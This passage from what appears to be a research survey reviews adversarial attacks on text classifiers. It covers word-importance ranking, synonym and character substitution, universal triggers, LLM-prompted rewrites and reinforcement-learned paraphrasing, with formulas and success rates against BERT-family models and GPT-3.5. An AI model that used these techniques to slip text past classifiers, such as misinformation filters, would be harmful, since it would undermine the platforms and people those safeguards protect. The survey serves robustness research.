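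In *XAI-Attack*, Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024) run DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on labelled texts that it did not train on. For each wrong prediction, they use LIME to find the word most responsible. LIME removes random words from the text, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. They then insert the word at the beginning of texts that DistilBERT had labelled correctly and keep the texts whose predicted label changes.

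They also counted how often some of these words occur in the training data. The table gives their examples from film reviews.

| Inserted word | New label | Labels flipped | Negative training examples | Positive training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strain | Negative | 1,511 | 70 | 36 |
| slaps | Negative | 849 | 52 | 23 |
| pedestrian | Negative | 778 | 13 | 3 |
| earnest | Positive | 397 | 42 | 96 |
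| innocence | Positive | 346 | 17 | 28 |
| provides | Positive | 260 | 3 | 63 |

Each word occurs more often with the label it triggers, so the counts correctly predict the direction of the effect, but they don't predict its strength. The ratio is 21 to 1 for "provides", which flips the fewest reviews, and less than 2 to 1 for "strain", which flips the most. Influence estimates also use the model's gradients, so they might predict the strength better, but this experiment doesn't test them.

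Bayer and colleagues chose these words as examples of bias, so the table can't show how often a lopsided word flips a label. They consider the words neutral, although "pedestrian" usually means dull in a film review. Some insertions change the meaning. Two annotators agreed with the original label for 88% of unaltered film reviews but only 75% of altered ones.

The altered reviews also fooled other models trained on the same data. A second copy of DistilBERT labelled 19% of them correctly, BERT 34% and RoBERTa 62%. This suggests that the training data caused part of the weakness, although these models also have similar architectures. Bayer and colleagues do not report an attack success rate because they consider it a poor measure of quality.

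### Can the explanations themselves be trusted?

LIME and the gradient methods can be wrong about which words a prediction depends on. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, propose checking these methods with adversarial examples. They argue that if a small edit flips the label, the model's reasoning must have changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. They attacked BERT and DistilBERT classifiers with synonyms, typos, and changed details such as names and numbers. For each successful attack, they scored how much an explanation method's ranking of the words changed after the edit, where 0 means the same ranking, 0.5 means unrelated rankings, and 1 means a reversed ranking.

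For BERT on film reviews, LIME scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the attack, and the plain gradient scored between 0.04 and 0.18. The gradient was the least sensitive of the six methods on all three data sets. This could be a problem for tracing methods that start from a gradient, such as the one in *Pair the Dots*.

However, part of the gap may come from the signs of the scores. With two labels, a word that supports one label counts against the other, so a method that gives signed scores for the predicted label will tend to reverse its ranking when the label flips, even if the model treats every word as before. A score that measures only the size of the gradient has no sign to reverse. The results fit this explanation, because every method except the plain gradient was less sensitive on news articles, which have four labels. A method that ranked words at random would also score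 about 0.5, well above the gradient.

One could apply the same test to training-data attribution by comparing the traced words before and after the label flips. Manna and Sett did not include such a method.

### Does replacing the revealed words flip the label?

A word can have a large influence score even though replacing it achieves nothing. To see why, suppose the attacker adds up the TracIn-WE contributions of a word $v$ over every training step. With plain gradient descent, each step on a training example $z$ moves the word's embedding by $-\eta\,\nabla_{e_v}\ell(z)$. If the gradient for the test text $z'$ stays roughly constant during training, the total is

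$$\sum_{z} \eta\,\nabla_{e_v}\ell(z)\cdot\nabla_{e_v}\ell(z') \;\approx\; -\,\Delta e_v\cdot\nabla_{e_v}\ell(z')$$

where $\Delta e_v$ is the distance and direction that the embedding moved during training. The score therefore estimates how much this movement reduced the loss on the test text. Replacing $v$ with another word $u$ changes the loss by about

$$(e_u - e_v)\cdot\nabla_{e_v}\ell(z')$$

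Both formulas contain the same gradient but multiply it by different things. "Charming" may rank first because its embedding moved a long way in a helpful direction, but if the embedding of "delightful" ended up close to it, swapping the two words will hardly change the prediction. A word whose embedding barely moved can rank last and still have a synonym that flips the label. A good ranking therefore has to depend on the replacement as well as the original word.

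Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, do this with replacement rules, such as changing "brilliant" to "brainy" in positive reviews. They build one set of rules from word counts alone, using pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI measures how much more often a word $w$ occurs with a label $y$ than it would if the two were unrelated:

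$$\text{PMI}(w,y) = \log\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

A rule that replaces $w$ with $u$ in texts labelled $y$ gets the score

$$\big[\text{PMI}(w,y)-\text{PMI}(u,y)\big] + \sum_{y'\neq y}\big[\text{PMI}(u,y')-\text{PMI}(w,y')\big]$$

The score is high if the original word is typical of the correct label and the replacement is typical of other labels. For replacing "brilliant" with "brainy", the two parts of the score are 6.17 and 2.37, for a total of 8.54. "Brainy" has a value of zero for the positive label, apparently because the training data contain it only in negative reviews.

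The researchers build another set of rules by testing replacements on the training texts. They replace each word with each of its synonyms and record how the average scores of six models change. A rule's score is its average effect over all the texts where it applies. To attack a new text, they apply the highest-scoring rules, changing up to 30% of the words, without querying the victim model.

The table compares the success rates of both sets of rules with those of PWWS, an attack that queries the victim model about individual words and their synonyms. PWWS needed about 176 queries per news article and 98 per film review. The averages cover 63 models, including BERT, its relatives and several versions of older architectures.

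| Data set and victim | Rules from word counts | Rules from model scores | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, average of 63 models | 39.6% | 69.0% | 69.1% |
| AG News, BERT | 19.7% | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| Movie Reviews, average of 63 models | 79.0% | 87.7% | 92.0% |
| Movie Reviews, BERT | 45.1% | 58.3% | 78.5% |

Word counts from the training data are useful for choosing replacements, but how much they help is uncertain because the comparison has no random-synonym control. The 30% limit allows six changes in a 20-word review, and six random synonyms might also flip the labels of many such reviews. Some of the rules also change a review's meaning. One replaces "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews, and another replaces "excruciating" with "harrowing" in negative ones.

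Other rules seem to work because of accidents in the training data. "Toilet" apparently occurs only in negative training reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones, which can easily happen if each word occurs just a few times. The earlier example with four reviews containing "best" showed how strongly a rare word's weight can depend on a few examples. An attribution method should be able to find those examples, but so should a text search of the training data for the word.

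The rules derived from model scores outperformed the counts by 9 to 29 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the scores reflecting the networks' own characteristics and the context of each word. Influence estimates also use information from the model, so they might improve on simple counts too, but unlike the model-based rules, they don't measure the effect of actual replacements.

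### Triggers that work on any text

The same few words can flip a classifier's predictions on many different texts. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short sequences to add to the beginning of every input. They started with a neutral word such as "the", repeated if necessary, and used gradients averaged over many texts to choose replacements that made the wrong label more likely. The sequence "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the researchers had excluded words that express sentiment.

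They then examined triggers for a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, adding "nobody" to the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of them as contradictions. "Nobody" also had the highest PMI with the contradiction label in the training data. The researchers next skipped the gradient search and added words with high PMI. The model's accuracy on these pairs fell from about 89% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". The result for "tv" is the most striking, since adding "no" or "nobody" to a sentence can change its meaning.

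The word counts were less helpful for other labels and tasks. No single word was very effective at making models predict that one sentence followed from the other. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models base this label on how many words the two sentences share, which a fixed trigger cannot increase for every pair. They also built 20 triggers from high-PMI words for models that find the answer to a question in a passage. The best of these worked only slightly better than adding the desired wrong answer alone, so word associations could not fully explain why the triggers from the gradient search worked.

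*Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, reports a similar limit in film-review classifiers. They tested the five words with the highest PMI on three small networks. The words flipped 10% to 20% of the predictions of an LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time, and 10% to 50% of those of a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of neighbouring words. They flipped none of the predictions of a network with a self-attention layer, the type of layer that BERT uses. All these rates are multiples of 10%, unlike the paper's other figures, so the test may have used very few reviews.

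However, a gradient search found a three-word trigger that flipped 43% of a self-attention network's predictions. The comparison with the PMI test is uneven because that test apparently added only one word at a time, but it suggests that the network had weaknesses that word counts didn't reveal. Li and colleagues think such networks rely less on individual words because they represent each word in the context of all the others.

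### What a ranking adds to direct queries

An attacker who can compute influence estimates for the victim classifier already has its parameters and can run it as many times as needed. Testing the removal of each word in a 20-word review takes 20 runs. Trying ten synonyms for every word takes 200 runs and directly measures the effect of each replacement. Scoring all the training examples in Movie Reviews takes about 9,000 gradients, although the attacker can store these and reuse them for other reviews. In the tweet experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, gradients from the misclassified tweets alone identified sensitive words about as well as tracing them through the training data did.

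Attribution could be more useful when the attacker can't see inside the victim model and wants to send it few queries. The attacker would rank the words on a substitute model and query the victim only to test the best replacements. Other methods can also produce such a ranking. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) scores all the words in a text with a single pass through a separately trained attention model, and combines these scores with an estimate of how much replacing each word would change the victim's prediction.

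A ranking from a substitute model is only useful if the victim model has similar weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues measured how often adversarial news articles built against one model fooled another. On average, 45% of those built against one LSTM also fooled another LSTM, but only 19% fooled models of the BERT family. Articles built against one BERT-type model fooled another 40% of the time. How the models split text into words, fragments or characters affected transfer more than their architecture did.

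### One rating for a whole collection of texts

Marzban, Thomas and Crick (2021), in *Targeting the Most Important Words Across the Entire Corpus*, give each word in a collection a single score that the attacker can use for any text. They train a convolutional network on part of the data. Its filters are sets of weights that respond to particular patterns in the word embeddings. The method, called activation maximisation, scores a word $v$ by how strongly it activates all the filters together:

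$$\text{importance}(v) = \sum_{f}\sum_{s}\sum_{i} \big|e_{v,i}\,F_{f,s,i}\big|$$

Here $e_{v,i}$ is coordinate $i$ of the word's embedding, and $F_{f,s,i}$ is the corresponding weight at position $s$ of filter $f$. The score uses absolute values, so it does not show which label a word supports.

Marzban and colleagues attack a text by swapping two neighbouring letters in each of its 10, 20 or 40 highest-scoring words, so that the classifier no longer recognises those words. They compared their method, activation maximisation, with WordBug, an earlier method that uses an LSTM to rank the words of each text separately. WordBug lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point more than activation maximisation on long film reviews, but activation maximisation lowered it by 4.6 points more on programming questions with 20 possible labels. For 40,000 texts, activation maximisation took 164 seconds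 and WordBug took 6,323.

However, the word scores only worked on the kind of text they came from. When the researchers used scores computed from film reviews to attack programming questions, the attack did worse than one that chose words at random. An attacker who computes influence estimates on unsuitable substitute data could therefore also do worse than choosing words at random.

### The Amherst attack

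In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) present an attack that is mostly prepared before deployment. They start with the 200 most frequent words in IMDb film reviews, excluding names and function words such as "the". For each word, they select 100 reviews that contain it and attack them with a modified version of TextFooler, a standard synonym attack. They record which substitutions flipped the classifier's label and in which direction.

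They then give each substitution a score based on four quantities:

$$\text{score} = C + L + F - S \pm \epsilon$$

$C$ is how much the substitution lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, and $L$ is a version of the LIME score adapted to substitutions. $F$ is the number of times the substitution flipped a label divided by the number of times the attack replaced the original word with anything. $S$ is a penalty for changing the meaning. The adjustment $\epsilon$ rewards substitutions that worked in earlier attacks and penalises those that failed. The method uses film reviews but never estimates the influence of a training example. All its information about the model comes from running the model on altered reviews.

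Against BERT, the attack succeeded 99.70% of the time with an average of 27.49 queries per review, while the next most efficient attack in the comparison needed 39.26. These averages exclude preparation, which for the 27.49-query version included practice attacks on 2,000 reviews from the test set. Without this practice, the attack needed an average of 29.11 queries and succeeded 98.51% of the time.

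The researchers also tried collecting the substitutions from a similar model instead of the victim. Without practice, this version succeeded 97.73% of the time and needed 31.22 queries per review. An attribution-based ranking would therefore have to compete with an attack that needs few queries and can be prepared on a substitute model. Five annotators gave the attacked texts their original label 95.6% of the time on average, but rated the texts' similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5.

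The recorded substitutions seem to reflect the training data. Enhos and colleagues report that replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" helps turn a positive label negative, but the reverse replacement doesn't necessarily turn a negative label positive. When they reversed the substitutions that worked in one direction, only 5.4% of the combined list matched those that worked in the other. They attribute this to differences in how often and in what contexts the words occur, and particularly to rare words.

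### How much accurate guidance is worth

*SMAB* (Pandey, Vashistha et al., 2025) offers some evidence of how much a good ranking of sensitive words would help an attacker. It estimates word sensitivity by querying a classifier, then passes the results to two existing attacks. The method repeatedly picks a word and finds sentences that contain it. A language model proposes ten replacements that fit the context, and the method records how often the classifier's label changes. Over 200,000 steps, it concentrates on the words that have flipped the most labels so far. It needs no training data, correct labels or model parameters.

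The replacements have to fit the sentence but can change its meaning. In a tweet that tells an airline "You are exceptional", replacing "exceptional" can rightly change the label. A high sensitivity score therefore doesn't mean the classifier relies on the word by mistake.

One attack prompts a large language model to rewrite a film review so that the same model will misclassify it. Pandey and colleagues added instructions that name the two most sensitive words in the review. The table compares the best success rates with and without these instructions.

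| Target model | Without sensitivity scores | With sensitivity scores | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.48% | 52.06% | 15.58 |
| Llama-2-7B | 60.20% | 61.69% | 1.49 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.70% | 37.16% | 0.46 |

The abstract reports a 15.58% improvement for GPT-3.5. This figure is in percentage points, and the relative increase is 43%. The gains on the other two models were tiny.

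Even the gain on GPT-3.5 may not come from the ranking. The gain was measured by comparing the best of 18 combinations of instructions and sensitivity scores with the best of only three sets of instructions without scores. The best result used scores computed on Qwen-2.5-7B. With the same instructions, GPT-3.5's own scores gave 46.06%, the lowest result among the six models that supplied scores. Either these models share many of their sensitive words, or the wording of the new instructions accounts for much of the gain. The comparison does not include a test that names two random words in the same instructions, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

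The other attack trains a language model to paraphrase reviews so that a classifier gets them wrong. Pandey and colleagues added a reward for paraphrases whose words are less sensitive than those of the original. Two of the researchers judged whether paraphrases that had flipped the label were really adversarial. The highest share judged adversarial was 27% without the reward and 39% with it. The 12.00% improvement reported in the abstract is this difference in percentage points, not a gain in attack success.

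The best attack success rate rose much more, from 30.64% to 93.03%, but the researchers judged only 26% of the sampled paraphrases from the 93.03% version to be adversarial. If the samples are typical, the best versions produced very roughly 20 to 24 real adversarial examples per 100 reviews with the reward, compared with about 8 without it. The results were also unstable, as the success rate of the 93.03% version fell to 20.89% when the temperature was raised slightly, which makes the generated text more random.

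## How other attacks choose and change words

Most evasion attacks on text do not use the victim classifier's training data. They look for important words by querying the victim, computing its gradients or explaining its prediction, though some rewrite the text without ranking its words. An attack that uses training-data attribution would have to outperform these methods at one of their steps.

### The four parts of an attack

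Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, break attacks down into four parts:

- **Goal:** what counts as success, such as any wrong label or one particular wrong label.
- **Allowed change:** how the attack may alter the text, for example by replacing a word with a similar one or swapping two letters.
- **Constraints:** tests that reject unsuitable versions, such as those that differ too much in meaning.
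- **Search:** how the attack decides which changes to try and which to keep.

*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) calls all the texts that the allowed changes can produce and that meet the constraints the "search space". A better search can find more of the adversarial examples in this space but none outside it. An attack with loose constraints can therefore succeed more often than one with a better search. Ranking words by influence would change only the search.

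Morris and colleagues applied this breakdown to 16 published attacks. Half of them use the same search, which ranks the words by importance and then works down the list, keeping the best replacement for each word. The table shows five of the attacks. A masked language model is trained to guess missing words. Beam search keeps several partly altered texts and extends the best of them.

| Attack | Allowed change | Main constraints | Search |
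|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words with similar embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Ranked words |
| BERT-Attack | Words suggested by a masked language model | Sentence similarity, number of changed words | Ranked words |
| BAE | Words suggested by a masked language model | Sentence similarity | Ranked words |
| HotFlip (word version) | Swaps chosen by gradient | Word similarity, part of speech, number of changed words | Beam search |
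| DeepWordBug | Inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced letters | Number of letter edits | Ranked words |

These five attacks date from 2017 to 2020. Their success rates are outdated because they were measured on small networks and early versions of BERT, but newer attacks still reuse their components.

### TextFooler: delete each word and compare

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust*, assume that the attacker sees the victim's label and scores but not its architecture, parameters or training data. They note that an attacker with access to the gradients could find the important words easily. Without gradients, their attack, TextFooler, deletes each word in turn and measures how much the probability of the correct label $y$ falls:

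$$I(w) = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{-w})$$

where $x_{-w}$ is the text without the word $w$. If the deletion changes the predicted label to $y'$, TextFooler adds the increase in the probability of that label, $p_{y'}(x_{-w}) - p_{y'}(x)$.

The table reuses the invented review "A charming film with a gentle, unhurried plot", which the classifier classifies as positive with a probability of 0.80. The probabilities in the table are also invented.

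| Deleted word | Probability of positive | Predicted label | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.48 | Negative | 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 |
| gentle | 0.69 | Positive | 0.11 |
| film | 0.78 | Positive | 0.02 |
| plot | 0.79 | Positive | 0.01 |
| unhurried | 0.86 | Positive | −0.06 |

Deleting "charming" flips the label, so the word's score is the 0.32 fall in the probability of positive plus the equal rise in the probability of negative, or 0.64. "Unhurried" has a negative score because the classifier is more confident without it. TextFooler also tests "a" and "with" but removes such common function words from the ranking.

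It then looks for replacements for "charming" in a table of embeddings that researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It takes up to 50 of the nearest words and keeps those with the same part of speech. It puts each one into the review and uses a second model to check that the sentence's meaning is still similar.

The victim classifier then scores the remaining versions. Suppose the probability of positive is 0.82 with "delightful", 0.45 with "winsome" and 0.38 with "bewitching". Both "winsome" and "bewitching" flip the label, so TextFooler chooses whichever keeps the sentence closer to the original, even if the other lowers the probability further. If no replacement had flipped the label, it would have kept the one that lowered the probability most and moved on to "gentle".

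Ranking the words uses only a small share of the queries. In Jin and colleagues' test on Movie Reviews, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries per review against BERT. With 20 words per review, about 21 queries were used to score the original text and the versions with one word deleted, and the other 145 or so to test replacements. An influence ranking that needed no queries would directly save about an eighth of the total. It could save more if it led the attack to a vulnerable word sooner.

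TextFooler's embedding table also ignores context. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out in *BAE* that "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor" could become "broke". In one of their tests, TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises".

### BERT-Attack and BAE: replacements that fit the sentence

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) avoids such replacements by using BERT to suggest words that fit the sentence. The suggestions come from the original BERT, a masked language model, and the attack targets a copy trained to classify reviews.

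To rank the words, BERT-Attack replaces each one with a mask token instead of deleting it, and records the fall in the victim's score for the correct label. To find replacements, however, it gives BERT the unmasked sentence. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT might well suggest "dog", which fits the sentence but changes the meaning. Leaving "cat" visible steers the suggestions toward related words. It also lets one run of BERT produce suggestions for every position, whereas masking would require a separate run for each word.

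BERT splits rare words into fragments, so replacing a rare word means choosing a combination of fragments. If a word has three fragments and BERT suggests ten alternatives for each, there are 1,000 combinations. BERT-Attack ranks them by their probability under BERT and tries the highest-ranked ones. For sentiment classifiers, it also uses a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms, because a masked language model rates "good" and "bad" as equally likely in many sentences.

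BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, but then masks the word and uses BERT to fill the gap. Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that this could change "the food was good" to "the food was bad". They use a sentence-similarity check to reject such changes, but BAE still replaced "powerful" with "short" in the comparison by Singh and colleagues.

BAE can also insert a new word next to an important one. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, it changed the sentence about delights and surprises to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and BERT labelled the result negative. "Lovely" and "pleasant" are both words of praise, so their meanings don't easily explain the change in label.

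In a 2020 test on Movie Reviews, BAE lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1% using only replacements, and to 32.1% using only insertions. When it could use either at each position, accuracy fell to 20.3%. For 24.3% of the reviews, an attack that could use both succeeded where replacements alone had failed. Ranking the original words can help an attack choose where to insert a word, but not which word to insert.

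Replacement words from BERT were less effective against a BERT classifier than TextFooler's, which lowered its accuracy to 30.7%. Garg and Ramakrishnan think this is because the masked language model and the classifier started from the same parameters, so a word that is probable under the language model may have little effect on the classifier.

Both attacks need the victim model's scores. Neither uses the victim's training data, although the general text used to pretrain BERT affects which words BERT suggests.

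### HotFlip: estimate every swap at once

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use gradients to choose both the position and the replacement. HotFlip represents each character or word as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose place in the list identifies the character or word. Swapping $a$ for $b$ removes the 1 at $a$ and puts one at $b$, so the loss changes by approximately

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_a}$$

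For a word with embedding $e_a$, this equals $(e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_a}\ell$, which is the replacement formula from the previous section. Suppose "charming" has the embedding $(0.5, 0.2)$ and the gradient of the loss there is $(1, -1)$. The table compares the estimates for two replacements with the actual changes in loss, using the probabilities from the TextFooler example.

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
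|---|---|---|---|
| delightful | (0.6, 0.35) | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| winsome | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.40 | 0.58 |

After one forward and one backward pass through the network, HotFlip can estimate the effect of every possible word swap, or about 600,000 swaps for a 20-word review and a vocabulary of 30,000 words. The estimates are inexact because they treat the loss as a straight line, but they rank "winsome" correctly.

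HotFlip uses beam search to make several changes and recomputes the gradient after each one, because one change can alter the effect of the next.

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly for networks that read text character by character. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news article changed the label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence). A character-level network builds a representation for any string of characters, and one unusual letter can move that representation close to those of unrelated words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a character change only if the result was not already a word in the vocabulary, because a typo usually leaves the intended word recognisable.

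HotFlip's word version was much less successful in the 2017 test. Each replacement had to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and function words could not be replaced. With one or two changes, HotFlip produced adversarial examples for only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those the network had labelled correctly. Some of the successful changes were odd, though replacing "good" with "terrific" in a negative review made the network label it positive, which fits the stronger praise. The low total shows how much strict constraints can limit an attack, even one with full access to the gradients.

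HotFlip needs the victim's parameters but none of its training data. Wallace and colleagues found universal triggers using the same kind of gradient estimate, averaged over many texts. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) describes A2T, which uses gradients only to rank the words and then tests replacements by querying the victim. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, A2T needed only about 18 queries per review.

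### Ranking words by explaining the prediction

Deleting one word at a time can hide the importance of words that have similar effects on the prediction. Suppose a classifier gives "A charming, delightful film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Deleting either adjective alone lowers the probability to 0.88, but deleting both lowers it to 0.50. Each adjective looks unimportant when tested alone, although together they raise the probability by 0.40.

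SHAP, a common method for explaining predictions, avoids this by measuring each word's effect with and without the other words. It averages these effects using the Shapley value, applied to training sentences in the earlier section on influence. Adding "charming" raises the probability by 0.38 if "delightful" is missing and by 0.02 if it is present, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.20. "Delightful" also gets 0.20, and the two values add up to the full difference between 0.50 and 0.90.

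Gniewkowski (2025), in *Rigorous Evaluation*, turns explanations of this kind into attacks. An attack based on SHAP alters only the words that contribute most to the prediction, so it has far fewer combinations to search. The dissertation covers attacks that aim for any wrong label and attacks that aim for a particular one. It also applies them to generative models such as ChatGPT and LLaMA, instructed to act as classifiers without task-specific training.

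An exact SHAP calculation for a 20-word review would require scores for about a million combinations of words, so in practice the method scores only a sample of them. Other attacks use LIME, as Bayer and colleagues did. *LimeAttack* (2023) applies it when the victim returns only a label. Deleting one word often leaves the label unchanged and so reveals nothing, but deleting several at once changes it more often, and LIME's linear model can estimate which words were responsible.

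*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) also changes the words with the largest LIME contributions. LimeAttack had already used explanations to attack transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, although the 2025 paper says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had. *Additive feature attribution explainable methods* (2023) had used explanations against other deep-learning text classifiers and reported better results than attacks that rank words by gradient or deletion.

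These attacks need labels or scores from the victim, and some explanation methods also use its gradients. None of them needs its training data.

### Character edits

DeepWordBug and TextBugger, two attacks from 2018 and 2019, rank the words by importance and then misspell the top ones. They insert, delete, replace or swap letters so that a reader still recognises the word but the classifier may not. A model with a fixed vocabulary treats the misspelling as an unknown word, while BERT splits it into different fragments. This often has a similar effect to deleting the word, but leaves no obvious gap for the reader.

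Another attack in Morris and colleagues' collection, by Pruthi and colleagues, also replaces letters with their keyboard neighbours to imitate typing errors. It tries the possible edits directly instead of ranking the words first. Character attacks don't need training data, but they usually need the victim's scores, and those that use gradients need its parameters.

### Paraphrase by reinforcement learning: TPRL

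A paraphrase can change a sentence's wording, word order and grammar at once. In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) present targeted paraphrasing via reinforcement learning (TPRL), which trains a language model to write paraphrases that a particular classifier gets wrong.

One attack fine-tunes FLAN-T5, a language model that follows written instructions, on pairs of sentences that mean the same thing. To teach the model to make substantial changes, the attack's training process excludes pairs whose sentences share too many words or keep them in the same order, leaving about 96,000 of the original 560,000 pairs.

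In the second stage, the model paraphrases texts from the classification data set and receives a reward for each one:

$$r = 0.5\,\big(1 - p_y(\hat{x})\big) + 0.5\,\text{MI}(x, \hat{x})$$

Here $p_y(\hat{x})$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label of the paraphrase $\hat{x}$. The second term, mutual implication, is the average of another model's estimates of whether the original implies the paraphrase and whether the paraphrase implies the original. Kassem and Saad prefer this to ordinary similarity scores, which can rate "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as nearly the same.

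Suppose one paraphrase lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.30 and has a mutual implication of 0.90, which gives it a reward of 0.80. Another lowers the probability to 0.05 but has a mutual implication of 0.20, so its reward is 0.575. Training makes paraphrases like the first more likely. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its original way of writing, because moving too far could make the text incoherent.

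For each text, the model generates ten paraphrases, and a separate tool selects the most fluent and faithful one for scoring. After training, Kassem and Saad generate a paraphrase for each example in the classifier's training set and discard those with a mutual implication below 0.5. They add the rest to the training set and train a new classifier, aiming to make it more robust.

TPRL uses the task's training data only as texts to paraphrase and never estimates which examples influenced a prediction. It also needs the victim classifier's probabilities for a very large number of texts during training. The smaller film-review data set in the study has 6,920 examples, so training for 30 rounds would require more than 200,000 queries if the classifier scored each example once per round. After training, the paraphrasing model can rewrite new texts without further queries.

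The four-part description is a poorer fit for attacks that train a model to generate adversarial examples, so *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) leaves them out. In TPRL, the reward combines the goal with the main constraint, and most of the search takes place during training. Pandey and colleagues used a variation on this approach, with a reward that favours less sensitive words.

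### Paraphrase in small pieces: TREPAT

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025) presents TREPAT, an attack that uses existing language models without training them further. TREPAT splits a text into fragments and prompts a language model to rephrase each one, for example in simpler or less formal language. Most rephrasings contain more changes than the attack needs, so TREPAT separates them into individual edits.

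In one example, the original sentence is "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent". The language model wrote "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". By comparing the two, TREPAT finds three edits:

- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease"

Two of these involve several words at once, so an attack that replaces words one by one could not easily produce them. TREPAT discards edits that only add or delete words and edits that change too much of the text. It then combines the remaining edits using beam search, keeping the five versions that lower the victim's score most. If it runs out of edits, it prompts the language model to rephrase the best version so far.

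The label may change only when several edits occur together. Suppose a classifier considers the food-price sentence credible with a probability of 0.80, and each edit lowers the difference between the two scores by 0.5. The probability falls to 0.71 after one edit, 0.60 after two and 0.47 after three. Undoing any one of the three edits restores the original label, so ranking individual words by influence or deletion can't identify a single word that explains the change.

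Przybyła and colleagues tested TREPAT on four kinds of misinformation detection and allowed only 50 queries per text, which they consider realistic for someone posting on social media. Under this limit, an attack that starts by ranking the words can use up all its queries before it changes anything. To examine this problem, they also ran a version of BERT-Attack that takes the words in random order. The table shows how often each version flipped the label of a BERT classifier.

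| Texts | Average length in words | Ranked by importance | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked for propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 30.9% | 16.8% |
| Twitter threads about rumours | 320 | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| News articles | 709 | 0% | 11.0% |

Ranking clearly helped with only one of the four kinds of text. The comparison accounts for the queries used in ranking, because the random version can use all 50 queries for replacements. A ranking from a substitute model, with or without attribution, would also leave all 50 for replacements, but Przybyła and colleagues did not test one.

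The best instructions usually asked for a style unlike the original text's. An informal style worked best for news and encyclopedia-like texts, while a formal one worked best for tweets. This may mean the classifiers depended partly on the style of their training texts, but the differences between instructions were small.

TREPAT needs the victim's score as a number, such as 27% credible, but not its parameters or training data. The researchers acknowledge that a real content filter would usually show only whether it accepted or rejected a post.

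### PivotAttack: groups of words when only the label is visible

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, describe an attack on classifiers that return only a label. They object to methods, such as LimeAttack, that score words separately, because words can depend on each other. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", "hard" and "resist" together express praise, although neither is positive alone.

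PivotAttack looks for a small group of words $S$ that keeps the label in place even when other words are missing. It masks random words outside the group and estimates how often the victim's label stays the same:

$$p_S = P\big(f(z) = f(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the victim's predicted label, $x$ is the original text and $z$ is a version with some words outside $S$ masked. The group qualifies if $p_S$ exceeds a chosen threshold. For the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" gave the highest value of any single word, but it was below the threshold. Adding "character" raised the value enough, so these two words became the pivot set.

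Each estimate requires several queries, so testing every group equally would waste queries. PivotAttack treats choosing which groups to test as a multi-armed bandit problem. It uses more queries on the groups that are hardest to tell apart and stops testing groups that are clearly worse. It also stops early on texts whose label hardly ever changes when random words are removed.

PivotAttack then replaces the pivot words with words that have similar embeddings, choosing versions that stay close to the original sentence. If this fails and it has queries left, it continues with the other words.

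Words that are enough to preserve a label may not be necessary for it. In "A charming, delightful film", keeping "charming" preserves the positive label with or without "delightful", so "charming" could form a pivot set alone. But replacing "charming" would still leave the label positive, because "delightful" supports it nearly as much.

Liang and colleagues measured how much the pivot set helps by replacing it with random words. Against an LSTM with a limit of 100 queries, the attack's success rate fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on Movie Reviews and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp business reviews. The pivot set therefore added 3 to 5 percentage points, and most of the successes on both data sets did not depend on it.

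PivotAttack needs no scores, gradients or training data.

### GAversary: evolution instead of ranking

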